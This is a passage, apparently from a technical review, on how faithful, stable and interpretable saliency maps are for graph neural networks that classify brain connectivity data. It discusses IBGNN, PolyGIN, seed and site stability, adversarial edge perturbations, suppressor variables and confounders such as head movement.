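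The linear weights show exactly what that pathway computes, but the GAT map uses attention scores, which don't include the effect of the later layers. Attention scores and linear weights are also on different scales, so the two maps can't show how much each pathway contributed to a prediction. The GAT map contains many connections between matching regions on the left and right sides of the brain. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign of healthy brain organisation, but attention may simply favour regions that are strongly correlated in almost everyone, as GNNExplainer may have done in the depression study by Gallo and colleagues.

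#### Networks that produce their own explanation

Some brain GNNs select important regions or connections as part of their design. BrainGNN does this with top-k pooling, so a region it discards may already have influenced the result through its neighbours.

The group behind *BrainGB* also developed IBGNN, which Cui, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Connectome-Based Brain Disorder Analysis*, tested on three disorders. Each message depends on the features of both regions and on the weight of the edge between them, so the network can use negative correlations. After training it, the researchers learn a mask M that is the same for everyone and multiply the edge weights by it:

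W′ = W ⊙ σ(M)

Here σ converts each mask value to a number between 0 and 1. The method adjusts M so that the network's predictions stay the same while most values become small. It is similar to GNNExplainer but gives one map for the whole dataset. The researchers then apply the mask to the scans and train the network further to produce a second version, IBGNN+.

| Dataset | People | GCN | BrainGNN | IBGNN | IBGNN+ |
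|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV infection | 70 | 70.0% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 84.3% |
| Bipolar disorder | 97 | 55.6% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 76.3% |

The improvement in accuracy from IBGNN to IBGNN+ is equivalent to classifying one or two more people correctly in the HIV dataset and three more in the bipolar dataset. This suggests that the mask does little harm to accuracy, but the samples are too small to show that it helps.

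The extra training also means that the mask describes the final model less reliably. The mask shows which edges IBGNN needed, but IBGNN+ may have learned to use the remaining edges differently. The formula also masks only the edge weights. Because the node features describe connectivity too, information about a masked connection can still reach the network.

Cui and colleagues support the maps by citing earlier studies of the same regions, and they show separate brain images for patients and controls. Because everyone shares the same mask, any difference between those images comes from the groups' average connectivity. The images would differ even if the network did not use that difference in connectivity.

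Explanations that aim to be as small as possible also have a more general problem. If weak connections in either hippocampus are enough for a prediction, the smallest explanation includes only one side, even for a patient with weak connections in both. A faithful explanation for this patient would include both sides. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, for some tasks, the smallest part of a graph that identifies the class has a faithfulness of zero.

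#### Exact attribution

Another approach is to design the network so that an established method gives exact results. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for integrated gradients, which normally estimates an average gradient from a limited number of points between the baseline and the real input. Because of this estimate, the scores may not add up exactly to the change in the logit.

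Their network, PolyGIN, is a GIN that replaces ReLU with

σ(z) = z + θz²

where θ is a trainable number for each channel. The logit is then a polynomial in the input features. Each layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so with L layers the degree is at most 2^L. A standard rule called Gauss–Legendre quadrature can calculate the average gradient of such a polynomial exactly from 2^(L−1) well-chosen points.

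For example, suppose a network with one layer and one input computes the logit y = x + x², with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, so the logit rises from 0 to 6. The gradient at x = 2 is 5, and multiplying it by the input gives 10, which is more than the actual rise of 6. With one layer, the gradient is needed at only one point, halfway between the baseline and the input. The gradient there, at x = 1, is 3, and multiplying it by 2 gives exactly 6.

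On five datasets of molecules, sentences and synthetic graphs, the restriction made PolyGIN at most 0.9 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary GIN, and on one of them PolyGIN was 0.7 points more accurate. With four layers, the scores from eight points added up correctly, apart from rounding errors. They also kept their signs, so evidence against the class remained visible.

Feng and colleagues compared their method with Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, ordinary integrated gradients and two other methods. They replaced the features of the highlighted nodes, or of all the other nodes, with shuffled features from the same graph. Their method had the best Fidelity+ and Fidelity− on every dataset.

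Exact calculation probably explains only part of this result. Ordinary integrated gradients used 50 points, which should come close to the exact scores on a smooth polynomial network. A clear gap between the two would need another explanation, such as a difference between the networks they were applied to. Feng and colleagues describe the result as evidence for the network and the attribution method together, so it doesn't show how much the method would improve on Grad-CAM on the same network.

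They did not test PolyGIN on brain scans. Its scores cover the node features but not the edges, and still depend on the choice of baseline. The design could in principle be extended to edge weights, because multiplying features by edge weights also produces a polynomial. If the correlations supplied both the features and the edge weights, the logit of a four-layer network would have a degree of at most 46, and 23 points would be enough to compute the scores exactly. Each correlation would then get one score for all its roles in the network, if researchers fixed in advance which edges to keep.

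## Do the maps survive a change of people, random seed or small detail in the input?

Even an exact attribution describes only one trained network and one scan. Researchers usually want a broader conclusion, so they need to know how much a map changes when they use scans from other people, retrain the network or alter a few connections in the input graph.

Chan and colleagues require an explanation to stay similar when the input changes slightly and the model's output stays similar. A large change in the map is suspicious in that case, but it doesn't prove an error, because a network can reach the same output in more than one way. If the output does change, a faithful map may have to change as well.

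A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, because it may not depend on the network. Sahoo and Mishra compared their method with a ranking of features by how often each occurs in the data. That ranking doesn't use the network, so it was identical for every random seed.

### Different people

Kim and Ye tested how stable Grad-CAM's maps of 400 regions were across the 942 people in their study of sex classification. They divided the people into ten folds of about 94. For each fold, they trained a network on the other nine and computed maps for the people left out. They averaged the maps over all 942 people to find the top 20 regions for each sex, then counted how many of these were also in the top 20 from a single fold, or from five folds combined. They did the same for CAM, using a GCN instead of their GIN.

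| Method | Class | Match from one fold | Match from five folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Female | 63.5% (SD 6.7) | 92.5% (SD 2.5) |
| Grad-CAM | Male | 65.5% (SD 5.2) | 87.5% (SD 7.5) |
| CAM | Female | 46.5% (SD 16.9) | 70.0% (SD 5.0) |
| CAM | Male | 62.0% (SD 25.4) | 92.5% (SD 2.5) |

Two random lists of 20 regions would match by 5% on average, so every result is far above chance. Grad-CAM was clearly more stable for women. For men, the one-fold averages were close, although CAM varied much more between folds. With five folds, CAM's lists for men matched better than Grad-CAM's by an average of one region in 20.

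The percentages overstate the agreement between different people because the full-sample average includes each fold's maps. If the scores were normally distributed, one fold would match about 15% of the full list even if the ten folds had nothing in common, and five folds would match about 40%. With the same distribution, a match of 63% to 66% implies that the lists from two separate folds would share about half of their regions.

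Each fold also had its own network, so the people and the network changed together. In the simplified GIN described earlier, Grad-CAM at the input gives everyone the same map, so any difference between folds would come entirely from the networks. Any two networks also shared eight-ninths of their training data.

A top-20 list can also exaggerate instability. In the male Grad-CAM map, the last four scores on the list were all 0.834 or 0.835, on a scale where the highest was 1. Tiny changes could reorder regions with such similar scores and push some off the list.

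Grad-CAM highlighted somatomotor and visual regions for both sexes, while CAM's lists contained neither. Four of CAM's eight highest-scoring regions were in Grad-CAM's top 20 for women, and none were in its top 20 for men. Kim and Ye interpret the additional systems as a sign that their method is more sensitive. But Grad-CAM was applied to a GIN and CAM to a GCN, so the GIN may have used regions that the GCN did not. Grad-CAM could also have highlighted regions that neither network relied on. Testing whether the maps are stable can't show which of these explanations is correct.

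### Why a group map is steadier than a person's map

Averaging cancels out much of what is particular to each person. Suppose one network produces all the maps, and the maps of any two people have an average correlation of r. The average maps of two separate groups of N people then have a correlation of

R = N r / (1 + (N − 1) r)

With r = 0.05 and N = 94, R is 0.83, so individual maps that barely resemble each other can produce very similar group maps. The overlap between Kim and Ye's folds suggests that the folds' average maps correlate at about 0.8, which could happen with an r of only 0.04. Kim and Ye did not report how similar the individual maps were, so r could be much higher.

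A stable group map may help describe what a network relies on in general, but it doesn't justify telling a patient that a particular region led to their diagnosis.

#### The same person at another visit

Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, tested maps for individual people. They used data from 875 people in ADNI to train an ordinary neural network, not a GNN, to predict scores on two cognitive tests, the MMSE and ADAS-Cog13, from the correlations between 200 brain regions.

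The researchers grouped the regions into seven brain systems, such as the visual and default mode networks. They deleted each system's connections in turn and recorded how much the predicted score changed, which gave a map of seven importance scores for each person. They measured the rank correlation between pairs of these maps.

| Maps compared | MMSE | ADAS-Cog13 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the same scan | 0.95 | 0.95 |
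| Same person at different visits | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Different people | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The comparison between visits covered 74 people, scanned a median of two years apart. Most of the agreement between one person's visits was also present between different people. Only about 0.15 of the correlation was specific to the person, although this part was statistically significant.

The near-perfect agreement within a scan was almost inevitable. The researchers removed fast fluctuations from the signal, then put the odd-numbered brain images in one half and the even-numbered ones in the other. Neighbouring images were usually only seconds apart, so both halves contained nearly the same activity.

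The drop between visits could occur even if the maps were faithful, because people's brains and cognitive abilities can change over two years, especially in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers also adjusted for differences between scanning protocols when they compared halves of a scan, but not when they compared visits. The network explained only 5% of the variation in MMSE scores and 9% in ADAS-Cog13 scores, and a better one might rely more on what distinguishes one person from another.

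### Different random seeds

Training starts from random weights and usually involves other random choices, such as the order of the examples. The random seed determines these choices. Networks trained with different seeds can be equally accurate but rely on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

In Sahoo and Mishra's experiments, the effect of the seed depended on both the data and the network. For a GCN on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers, the top features from different seeds had an average Jaccard index of 0.90, which corresponds to about 19 shared features in two lists of 20. For a GAT on CiteSeer, a similar dataset, the average was 0.11, or about four shared features. We can therefore infer little about one network or dataset from tests on another.

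Some brain maps are stable across seeds. *Learning Multi-Scale Hypergraph for High-Order Brain Connectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a model whose edges can join more than two regions and which learns a score for each region's part in those edges. Across seeds, the top 20 regions had a Jaccard index above 0.80 on ADNI and above 0.73 on PPMI, a Parkinson's dataset, so roughly 17 or 18 of the 20 stayed the same. In the RE-CONFIRM tests, most maps of ordinary GNNs also changed little after a new random start.

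These results make it unlikely that the random seed determined which regions ranked highest. They don't support the hypergraph paper's stronger claim that stability reinforces the map's "biological reliability". If a dataset's patients moved more in the scanner than its controls, every seed could lead to a network that relied on movement.

Similar predictions don't guarantee similar explanations either. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared several sources of randomness in training. Models in larger sets of equally good models did not necessarily differ more in their predictions or in the features behind them, so researchers have to compare the maps themselves.

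The explanation method can also add randomness. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this from the randomness of training by changing the training seed while keeping the explanation settings fixed, and then repeating the explanation for a single trained model. Grad-CAM is deterministic, so repeating it on the same network and scan gives the same map. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, so it can give a different map each time.

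### Small changes chosen to alter the map

Two research groups, neither of which used brain data, searched for small changes to a graph that would alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, added or removed two edges but kept every edge that the original explanation highlighted. They designed the changes for GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, which all score edges with a mask. PGExplainer trains a small network to produce the masks, and GSAT learns them together with the classifier. They then tested CAM on the altered graphs. The table shows how many of the highlighted edges dropped out of the explanation for a set of molecules.

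| Method | Two random changes | Two chosen changes |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 35% | 65% |
| PGExplainer | 45% | 65% |
| GSAT | 26% | 70% |
| CAM | 18% | 38% |

CAM was the most stable of the four methods, but the researchers did not choose the changes to affect it, so other changes might affect it more. The random changes also had a large effect. Some of the effect on GNNExplainer may come from its random starting mask, and running it twice on the unaltered molecule would show how much. CAM has no such randomness. Two bonds can be a substantial part of a small molecule, so even the random changes may not count as small.

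*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) tested how changing a graph's edges affects explanations, including Grad-CAM maps. The study used a GCN that classified nodes in artificial graphs with planted shapes. The researchers chose edge changes, an average of three to seven per node, to mislead another explanation method, PGExplainer, and then computed Grad-CAM maps for the altered graphs. The Jaccard index between Grad-CAM's map and the planted answer fell from 0.708 to 0.397 on one dataset and by 26% to 42% on the other five.

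Almost all predicted classes stayed the same, but the probabilities changed by an average of 9 to 16 percentage points. The network's behaviour had changed noticeably, so some change in the map may have been justified.

The altered graphs also made the planted answer harder to find. On the dataset with the largest drop, the score of randomly generated maps fell 44%, from 0.170 to 0.096, and Grad-CAM's score fell by the same proportion. On the other datasets, Grad-CAM lost a larger share of its score than random maps did, so the added difficulty may not fully explain its decline.

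By contrast, 15 random changes hardly affected PGExplainer's accuracy on the six larger graphs. But these changes could fall anywhere in graphs of about 300 to 1,000 nodes, so most were probably too far from the node to affect its classification. When the researchers randomly rewired 16 edges near the node, accuracy fell sharply, but between 16% and 27% of the predicted classes also changed. Neither version tests random changes that reach the node's surroundings without altering its class.

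After the chosen changes, PGExplainer's maps matched the planted answer considerably less well, yet their cosine similarity to the original maps was still 0.92 to 0.99. Maps can therefore differ in important ways even when their cosine similarity is high, as it was in the RE-CONFIRM tests.

### Guaranteed stability and its cost

The first group later developed XGNNCert, which guarantees that part of an explanation will survive a limited number of edge changes. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, describe it in three steps:

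1. The method assigns every possible edge to one of T groups and makes T versions of the graph. Each version contains the real edges from one group, plus all possible edges from some of the other groups, whether or not they exist in the original graph.
2. A network classifies each version, and the majority decides the class.
3. An explanation method scores the edges in each version that agrees with the majority. The edges that most often score highly form the final explanation.

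Changing one edge can affect only one version, and therefore only one vote for the class. If class A leads class B by 20 votes to 10, four changes can narrow the lead to 16 to 14 at most. The same reasoning applies to the votes for edges. On graphs with a planted house-shaped pattern of five edges, the method guaranteed that at least two of the five would remain in the explanation after an average of 6.2 changes of any kind.

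This takes T times as much computation as the original explanation method, and the researchers set T between 30 and 90. It also needs extra memory and usually reduces accuracy. For PGExplainer on molecules with benzene rings, explanation accuracy fell from 0.552 to between 0.421 and 0.497, depending on T. The GCN's classification accuracy fell from 75.8% to between 70.0% and 74.6%. The explanation also describes the voting system instead of the original network, so researchers would have to use that system for classification too.

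The guarantee would be very limited for a brain graph. With 70 votes, it could cover at most 35 changed edges. Kim and Ye's graphs had about 24,000 connections each, and keeping the strongest 25% instead of 30% would remove about 4,000 of them. Each of the 70 versions would also contain only about 340 of the person's own connections, plus about 24,000 added ones that were the same for everyone. The researchers did not test the method on brain scans or with Grad-CAM.

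### Ordinary changes in brain data

A brain graph changes whenever researchers repeat the scan or adjust the processing. Repeat scans differ partly because each is too short to measure the correlations between regions exactly. If two regions have a true correlation of 0.30 and a scan provides the equivalent of 50 independent measurements, about two-thirds of scans will give a value between 0.16 and 0.43. With 200 measurements, the range narrows to 0.23 to 0.36. Bhat and colleagues found slightly better agreement between the two halves of longer scans, although scan length also varied with the scanning protocol.

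Repeat scans of the same person also differ for other reasons, such as movement and alertness. Bhat and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the average reliability of a single connection at about 0.29, so less than a third of the measured variation between people reflects differences that persist from scan to scan.

A threshold can turn a small difference into a large one. In a graph like Kim and Ye's, a cutoff of 0.30 converts a correlation of 0.31 to 1 and a correlation of 0.29 to 0. If the true correlation is exactly at the cutoff, the connection will appear in about half of the scans, however long they are. If the graph keeps the actual correlations above the cutoff, the jump shrinks from 1 to about 0.3 but doesn't disappear. Kim and Ye computed their maps only at a threshold of 30%.

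The choice of atlas changes the graph's nodes. A coarse atlas can merge areas with different functions, while a fine one averages fewer voxels per region, which makes the correlations noisier. To compare maps from two atlases, researchers have to transfer both to voxels or to larger brain systems, and some of the disagreement between the maps may come from the transfer.

#### What supports the claim that tiny changes shift the maps

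Pakravan (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, writes that imperceptible changes in connectivity "often trigger drastic shifts in saliency subgraphs" without changing the classification. The review cites no study for this claim. Pakravan also trained a graph attention network to distinguish 74 people with cocaine use disorder from 64 controls and examined the confidence of its predictions, but did not compute saliency maps.

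The two studies of deliberately chosen edge changes show that such shifts can happen in other kinds of graphs. They don't show that ordinary variation in brain scans often causes them, because the worst possible change has a much larger effect than a typical one. For example, if a region's score responds linearly to small changes in the 79,800 possible connections between 400 regions, the change that moves the score most has about √79,800, or 280, times the effect of a typical random change of the same overall size.

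Real variation probably lies between these extremes. Head movement alters many connections together, so its effects are less likely to cancel out than those of independent noise, and they aren't necessarily tiny.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by comparing maps from two scans of the same person, taken close together, and reporting how much both the maps and the network's output changed. They could then repeat the comparison with several thresholds and atlases. Comparing maps from different people, as in the study by Bhat and colleagues, would show how much agreement to expect from the shared pattern alone.

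### Averaging maps and reporting uncertainty

The simplest remedy for variation between seeds is to train several networks and average their maps, as Arslan and colleagues did. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which compares explanations from equally good models of driving scenes, suggests looking for a consensus explanation and using the variation between models to measure uncertainty.

An average map can misrepresent the individual networks. If half of them rely on the left hippocampus and half on the right, the average map highlights both, although no single network uses both. Showing the separate maps would reveal the split. Averaging maps works better when researchers also classify people by the networks' average logit. If each map's scores add up to its network's logit, the average map's scores add up to the average logit. With Grad-CAM, this requires averaging the maps before applying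 ReLU.

*Interpretable AI for relating brain structural and functional connectomes* (2022) describes a model that predicts functional connectivity from the physical pathways between brain regions. The researchers retrained it on 100 different splits of the data, each with a new random start, and reported how often the explanation selected each connection. The same group of connections appeared in all the runs. They also used resampling to test whether differences between people with high and low cognitive scores were larger than expected by chance.

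If each run selected 20 of 400 regions at random, any given region would appear in 5% of runs. A region that appeared in 95% of runs would deserve more confidence than one that appeared in 30%, even if both made the final list. But 100 splits of the same data share most of their participants, so they don't count as 100 independent studies.

Pakravan proposes calculating a full probability distribution for the map:

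p(M | G, y) = ∫ p(M | G, y, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

M is the map, G the brain graph, y the class, θ the network's weights and D the training data. The formula combines the results from all plausible sets of weights, with more influence for those that the data support better. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so researchers would have to approximate it with a limited number of networks. They could then report a range for each region's score.

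Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computing. Researchers train one network and run it many times with random parts switched off. Pakravan used it to estimate uncertainty about predictions, and it indicated little uncertainty about the network's weights even when the classification was wrong. It could therefore also make a map look more certain than it is. Training networks from different random starts avoids relying on one set of weights, but chance patterns in the shared training data can still affect all of them. To include that uncertainty, researchers also have to vary which people they train on.

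## If a map is faithful to the model, does it show what differs in the patients' brains?

A faithful map can highlight parts of the scan that do not differ between patients and controls, because a network can make good use of a connection that the disorder has not changed. The network can also ignore connections that the disorder has changed.

### A useful connection that the disorder hasn't changed

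Suppose a disorder changes one connection, x₁, but noise from head movement also affects it. The same noise affects a second connection, x₂, which has nothing to do with the disorder:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is 1 in patients and −1 in controls, and d is noise unrelated to the diagnosis. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves s. Its weights for the two connections, 1 and −1, are equal in size.

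*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) used this example to warn against treating a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it holds no information about the diagnosis but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

If d has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the groups are the same size, the best possible accuracies are:

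| Connections available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| x₁ only | 84% |
| x₂ only | 50% |

Deleting x₂ therefore lowers the classifier's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and retraining without x₂ doesn't recover the loss. A faithful map has to highlight x₂, and both kinds of deletion test will confirm that it matters.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common methods give in a more general version of this example. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and a standard deletion test all give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

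Looking only at the highest scores doesn't solve the problem. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the suppressor twice the weight of the informative feature. The suppressor's correlation with the class is only 0.04, but using it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

Comparing the maps of patients and controls can help show which features differ between the groups. If a method multiplies each feature by its gradient and then applies ReLU, x₂ has an average score of 0.40 in both groups, while x₁ averages 1.08 in patients and 0.08 in controls. A map of patients alone would not show this difference. The comparison is less reliable for a nonlinear network, because its gradients can differ between the groups.

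The example also shows that "relying on a feature" is ambiguous. In a real scan, more head movement would raise x₁ and x₂ together and leave the output unchanged. The output depends on x₂ when x₂ changes alone, which is what gradients and deletion tests measure, but it doesn't depend on the noise that x₂ records. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that such cases call into question the idea of a model "using" a feature.

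### Why connectivity data invite this

Connections in a functional connectivity graph share much of their noise. In a graph with 90 regions, noise in one region's signal affects all 89 of its correlations, and head movement affects many regions at once. A network could therefore learn to reduce the noise in most connections by subtracting other connections that contain part of the same noise.

A short scan also adds errors, because it gives only a rough estimate of each correlation. Castellani and Wheelock (2026) point out in *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping* that these errors enter a GNN twice when the same matrix supplies both the edges and the node features. They analyze accuracy, not saliency maps, and find that message passing improves predictions only in a narrow range of conditions.

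In real data, too, what a model uses can differ from what varies in the brain. *Network level enrichment provides a framework* describes linear models that predict age from resting-state connectivity. The models' raw weights pointed to different brain systems than forward models, which describe how the measurements change with age. Suppressors could explain this, but overlapping information between connections could also contribute.

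#### Correcting for suppressors

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

In the example, the output is s, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* used this correction on models of 400 brain regions, for the same reason.

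The corrected map shows which features vary with the model's output, including features that the model doesn't use, so it can't replace a faithful map for checking what the model relies on.

It also works less well when the model removes only part of the noise. If a classifier computes x₁ − 0.5x₂, its output is s + 0.5d, and the suppressor x₂ scores 0.5. Comparing x₂ directly between patients and controls would still show no difference.

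The correction is harder to extend to deep networks. PatternAttribution, a related method, gives suppressors a score of zero in the linear case. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (2021), Budding, Eitel and colleagues tested it on an image network that detected artificial lesions in MRI slices with about 94% accuracy. PatternAttribution and two other methods marked lesions in some slices that had none.

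#### How often suppressors rank highly

In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) replied that the original examples had unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain, divided the recordings into two made-up conditions, and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes carrying it, then trained two kinds of linear classifier.

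Electrodes without the signal rarely ranked in the top ten, especially when the signal was widespread. These false positives occurred when the signal was weak and disappeared when it was strong.

This is good evidence that suppressors don't make every map misleading, but it is less reassuring about psychiatric disorders. Gallo and colleagues' depression classifiers averaged only 61% balanced accuracy, which suggests a weak signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also caution that it is hard to know which of their simulated cases a real problem resembles.

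### A changed connection that the network ignores

A faithful map can also leave out connections that differ between patients and controls. Keep x₁ = s + d, but now let another connection record the same information with extra noise:

x₃ = x₁ + e

If e is independent of everything else and has a standard deviation of 1, a classifier using x₃ alone could classify 76% of people correctly. But x₃ adds no information to x₁, so the best classifier gives it a weight of zero. A faithful map of that classifier leaves out x₃, even though this connection differs substantially between the groups.

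When two connections are equally informative, small details of training can decide which one the network uses. Researchers often make this choice before training by keeping only the connections that seem most predictive. In *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested the discarded connections in four datasets with more than 12,000 people. Models could still make significant predictions from these connections, but the connections suggested different neurobiological explanations.

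If a region doesn't appear on a map, that is therefore weak evidence that the disorder leaves the region unchanged. Overlapping information between regions may also explain some of the disagreement between published biomarkers.

Some real differences are too small to help a classifier much. *Using Functional or Structural Magnetic Resonance Images and Personal Characteristic Data*, a study of ADHD and autism, notes that groups can differ on average while their individual values overlap heavily. For example, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of 500 people would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.002), but a classifier using it alone would be only 54% accurate.

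### Scanner site, head movement, age and sex

A suppressor is unrelated to the diagnosis, whereas a confounder is related to both the scan and the diagnosis, so a network can use it as a shortcut. For example, head movement is a confounder in a dataset whose patients moved more than its controls.

The ABIDE autism data offer several possible shortcuts. Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2025), in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, list the participants from 20 sites, and the sites differ in more than their scanners:

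| Site | People | Autistic | Male | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USM | 67 | 64% | 100% | 22.6 |
| NYU | 172 | 43% | 79% | 15.3 |
| SDSU | 27 | 30% | 78% | 14.4 |

Always predicting "control" would be right for 54% of the 870 people. Predicting the more common diagnosis at each site would be right for 58%, without using any information about their brains. That improvement is small, but many classifiers also do only slightly better than guessing.

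Dong and colleagues' classifiers did not improve significantly when given age, sex, IQ and measures of image quality and movement along with the scans. This doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a network may already be able to infer age or movement from the scan.

#### Can a map expose a shortcut?

Saliency maps have exposed shortcuts in other fields. Researchers call these shortcuts Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) revisits a well-known case in which an image classifier recognised horses partly from a watermark on some of the photographs, and the maps highlighted the watermark.

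Brain imaging has shortcuts of this kind too. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) cites a bias in a public brain-tumour MRI dataset that may have come from how radiologists selected the slices. But there appears to be no published case of a saliency map exposing a shortcut in a GNN that classifies brain graphs.

One reason may be that shortcuts are harder to recognise in a brain graph than in a photograph, where anyone can see that a watermark is not part of a horse. Head movement has no region of its own in the graph, and it changes connections that researchers might also expect a disorder to change.

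Suppressors also make the map harder to interpret. One network might subtract the effect of movement from its prediction, while another treats movement as a sign of autism. The same connections could score highly in both maps, and Wilming and colleagues note that explanation methods don't distinguish between the two cases.

Researchers can use the movement measurements that usually accompany a scan to test whether a network removes the effects of movement or uses movement as a shortcut. If it removes them successfully, its output among controls should be unrelated to how much each person moved. If controls who moved more get higher autism scores, the network is probably using the shortcut. Similar tests work for age, sex and site.

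Errors can also help show what a network has learned. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that models linking brain data to personal traits fail for people who don't fit the typical profile in the sample. We would expect these failures if a model relied partly on that profile instead of the trait it was meant to predict.

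### Do explanations hold at an unseen hospital?

Testing a network at a new site removes one kind of shortcut, because knowing the proportion of patients at each training site no longer helps. *Towards Graph Neural Networks with Domain-Generalizable Explainability for fMRI-Based Brain Disorder Diagnosis* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced XG-GNN, which is designed so that both the diagnosis and the explanation generalize to new sites.

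They used scans of 834 people from 16 ABIDE sites. They trained the network on 15 sites, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for three test sites. Accuracy averaged 70.7%, compared with 68.8% for the best competing method.

XG-GNN doesn't use Grad-CAM. It learns a connectivity matrix for each person from the activity of their brain regions over time, and a GCN then classifies the resulting graph. The explanation is the absolute difference between the average learned matrices of patients (M⁺) and controls (M⁻):

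Δ = |M⁺ − M⁻|

One term in the training loss favours networks for which Δ is similar across the training sites. Removing it lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 70.0% but raised the AUC from 76.3 to 77.5, so the term had no clear effect on the quality of predictions.

At the unseen sites, Δ highlighted the limbic system, a group of regions involved in emotion and memory. Qiu and colleagues say the explanation held across sites and matches earlier autism research, but they support this with brain-network images and report no measure of similarity.

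Ordinary correlations showed almost no difference between patients and controls at these sites. The researchers take this as a sign that their learned matrices capture more than correlations do. However, the network may have learned to produce the same limbic pattern whenever its output favours autism, whatever feature of the scan that output depends on. Δ would then look similar at every site even if patients' limbic connections were normal. Training networks on shuffled diagnoses would show how much of the pattern comes from the training method.

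In a follow-up, *MetaExplainer*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2025) add depression data from REST-meta-MDD. The AUC was 65.3 for depression and 76.3 for autism. The autism figure matches XG-GNN's to two decimal places, so it is probably the same result rather than a second confirmation. The researchers again report that the explanations are stable across centres, and they link depression to changes in the somatomotor network.

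Even a stable explanation at an unseen site can reflect a shortcut, for example if autistic people move more than controls at every hospital.

### When the classifier is weak or its accuracy is doubtful

A weak classifier's map mostly reflects variation that is unrelated to the diagnosis. Suppose a network's logits are normally distributed with the same spread in two groups of equal size. At 60% accuracy, the diagnosis accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the logits. The other 94% comes from differences between people in the same group. A map explains the whole logit, so it can be faithful to the model and still show little about the disorder.

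High accuracy would be more reassuring, but only if it is genuine and belongs to the network that the map explains. Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Anatomy*, show how difficult this can be to establish. They report two analyses of autism data from ABIDE:

| People in the analysis | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | GCN with 116 regions | 73.3% |
| 400 | GCN with 39 regions | 84.0% |
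| 400 | Five GATs combined | 95.0% |
| 1,035 | BrainGAT | 58.3% |
| 1,035 | Support vector machine | 69.4% |

The 95% accuracy comes from a single test on 60 people, so it probably means 57 correct answers. The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 98%, which doesn't allow for the possibility that they chose the best of several models. The test set also came from the same sites as the training set, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would work at a new hospital.

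Madani and colleagues list further problems with their own results. An accuracy of 84.0% is impossible with 60 people, because 50 correct answers give 83.3% and 51 give 85.0%. Results on the test set may have influenced which version of the combined GATs they kept. In the larger analysis, the step that adjusted for scanner differences used the diagnoses, and they could not confirm that it used only the training data.

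The saliency map comes from the GCN with 73.3% accuracy, so it doesn't explain the 95% result. A reader who saw only the best accuracy and the map could easily assume they came from the same model. The map's highest scores are for the posterior cingulate cortex (14.2%) and the precuneus (11.8%), both part of the default mode network, which earlier studies have linked to autism.

The researchers present the highlighted regions as hypotheses. They did not compare explanation methods numerically, train with different random seeds or shuffle the diagnoses, and they say the map can't rule out effects of site, movement, age or sex. They add that explainer masks need tests of stability and fidelity before anyone treats them as reliable.

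### Using a map to suggest hypotheses

A hypothesis can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as someone tests it independently. *Characterizing Psychiatric Disorders Through Graph Neural Networks* ranked 4,950 connections by their influence on a GNN, then tested whether prominent ones correlated with symptom scores in people with schizophrenia. That test is more informative than matching the list to earlier studies, because the network learned to predict diagnoses, not symptom scores.

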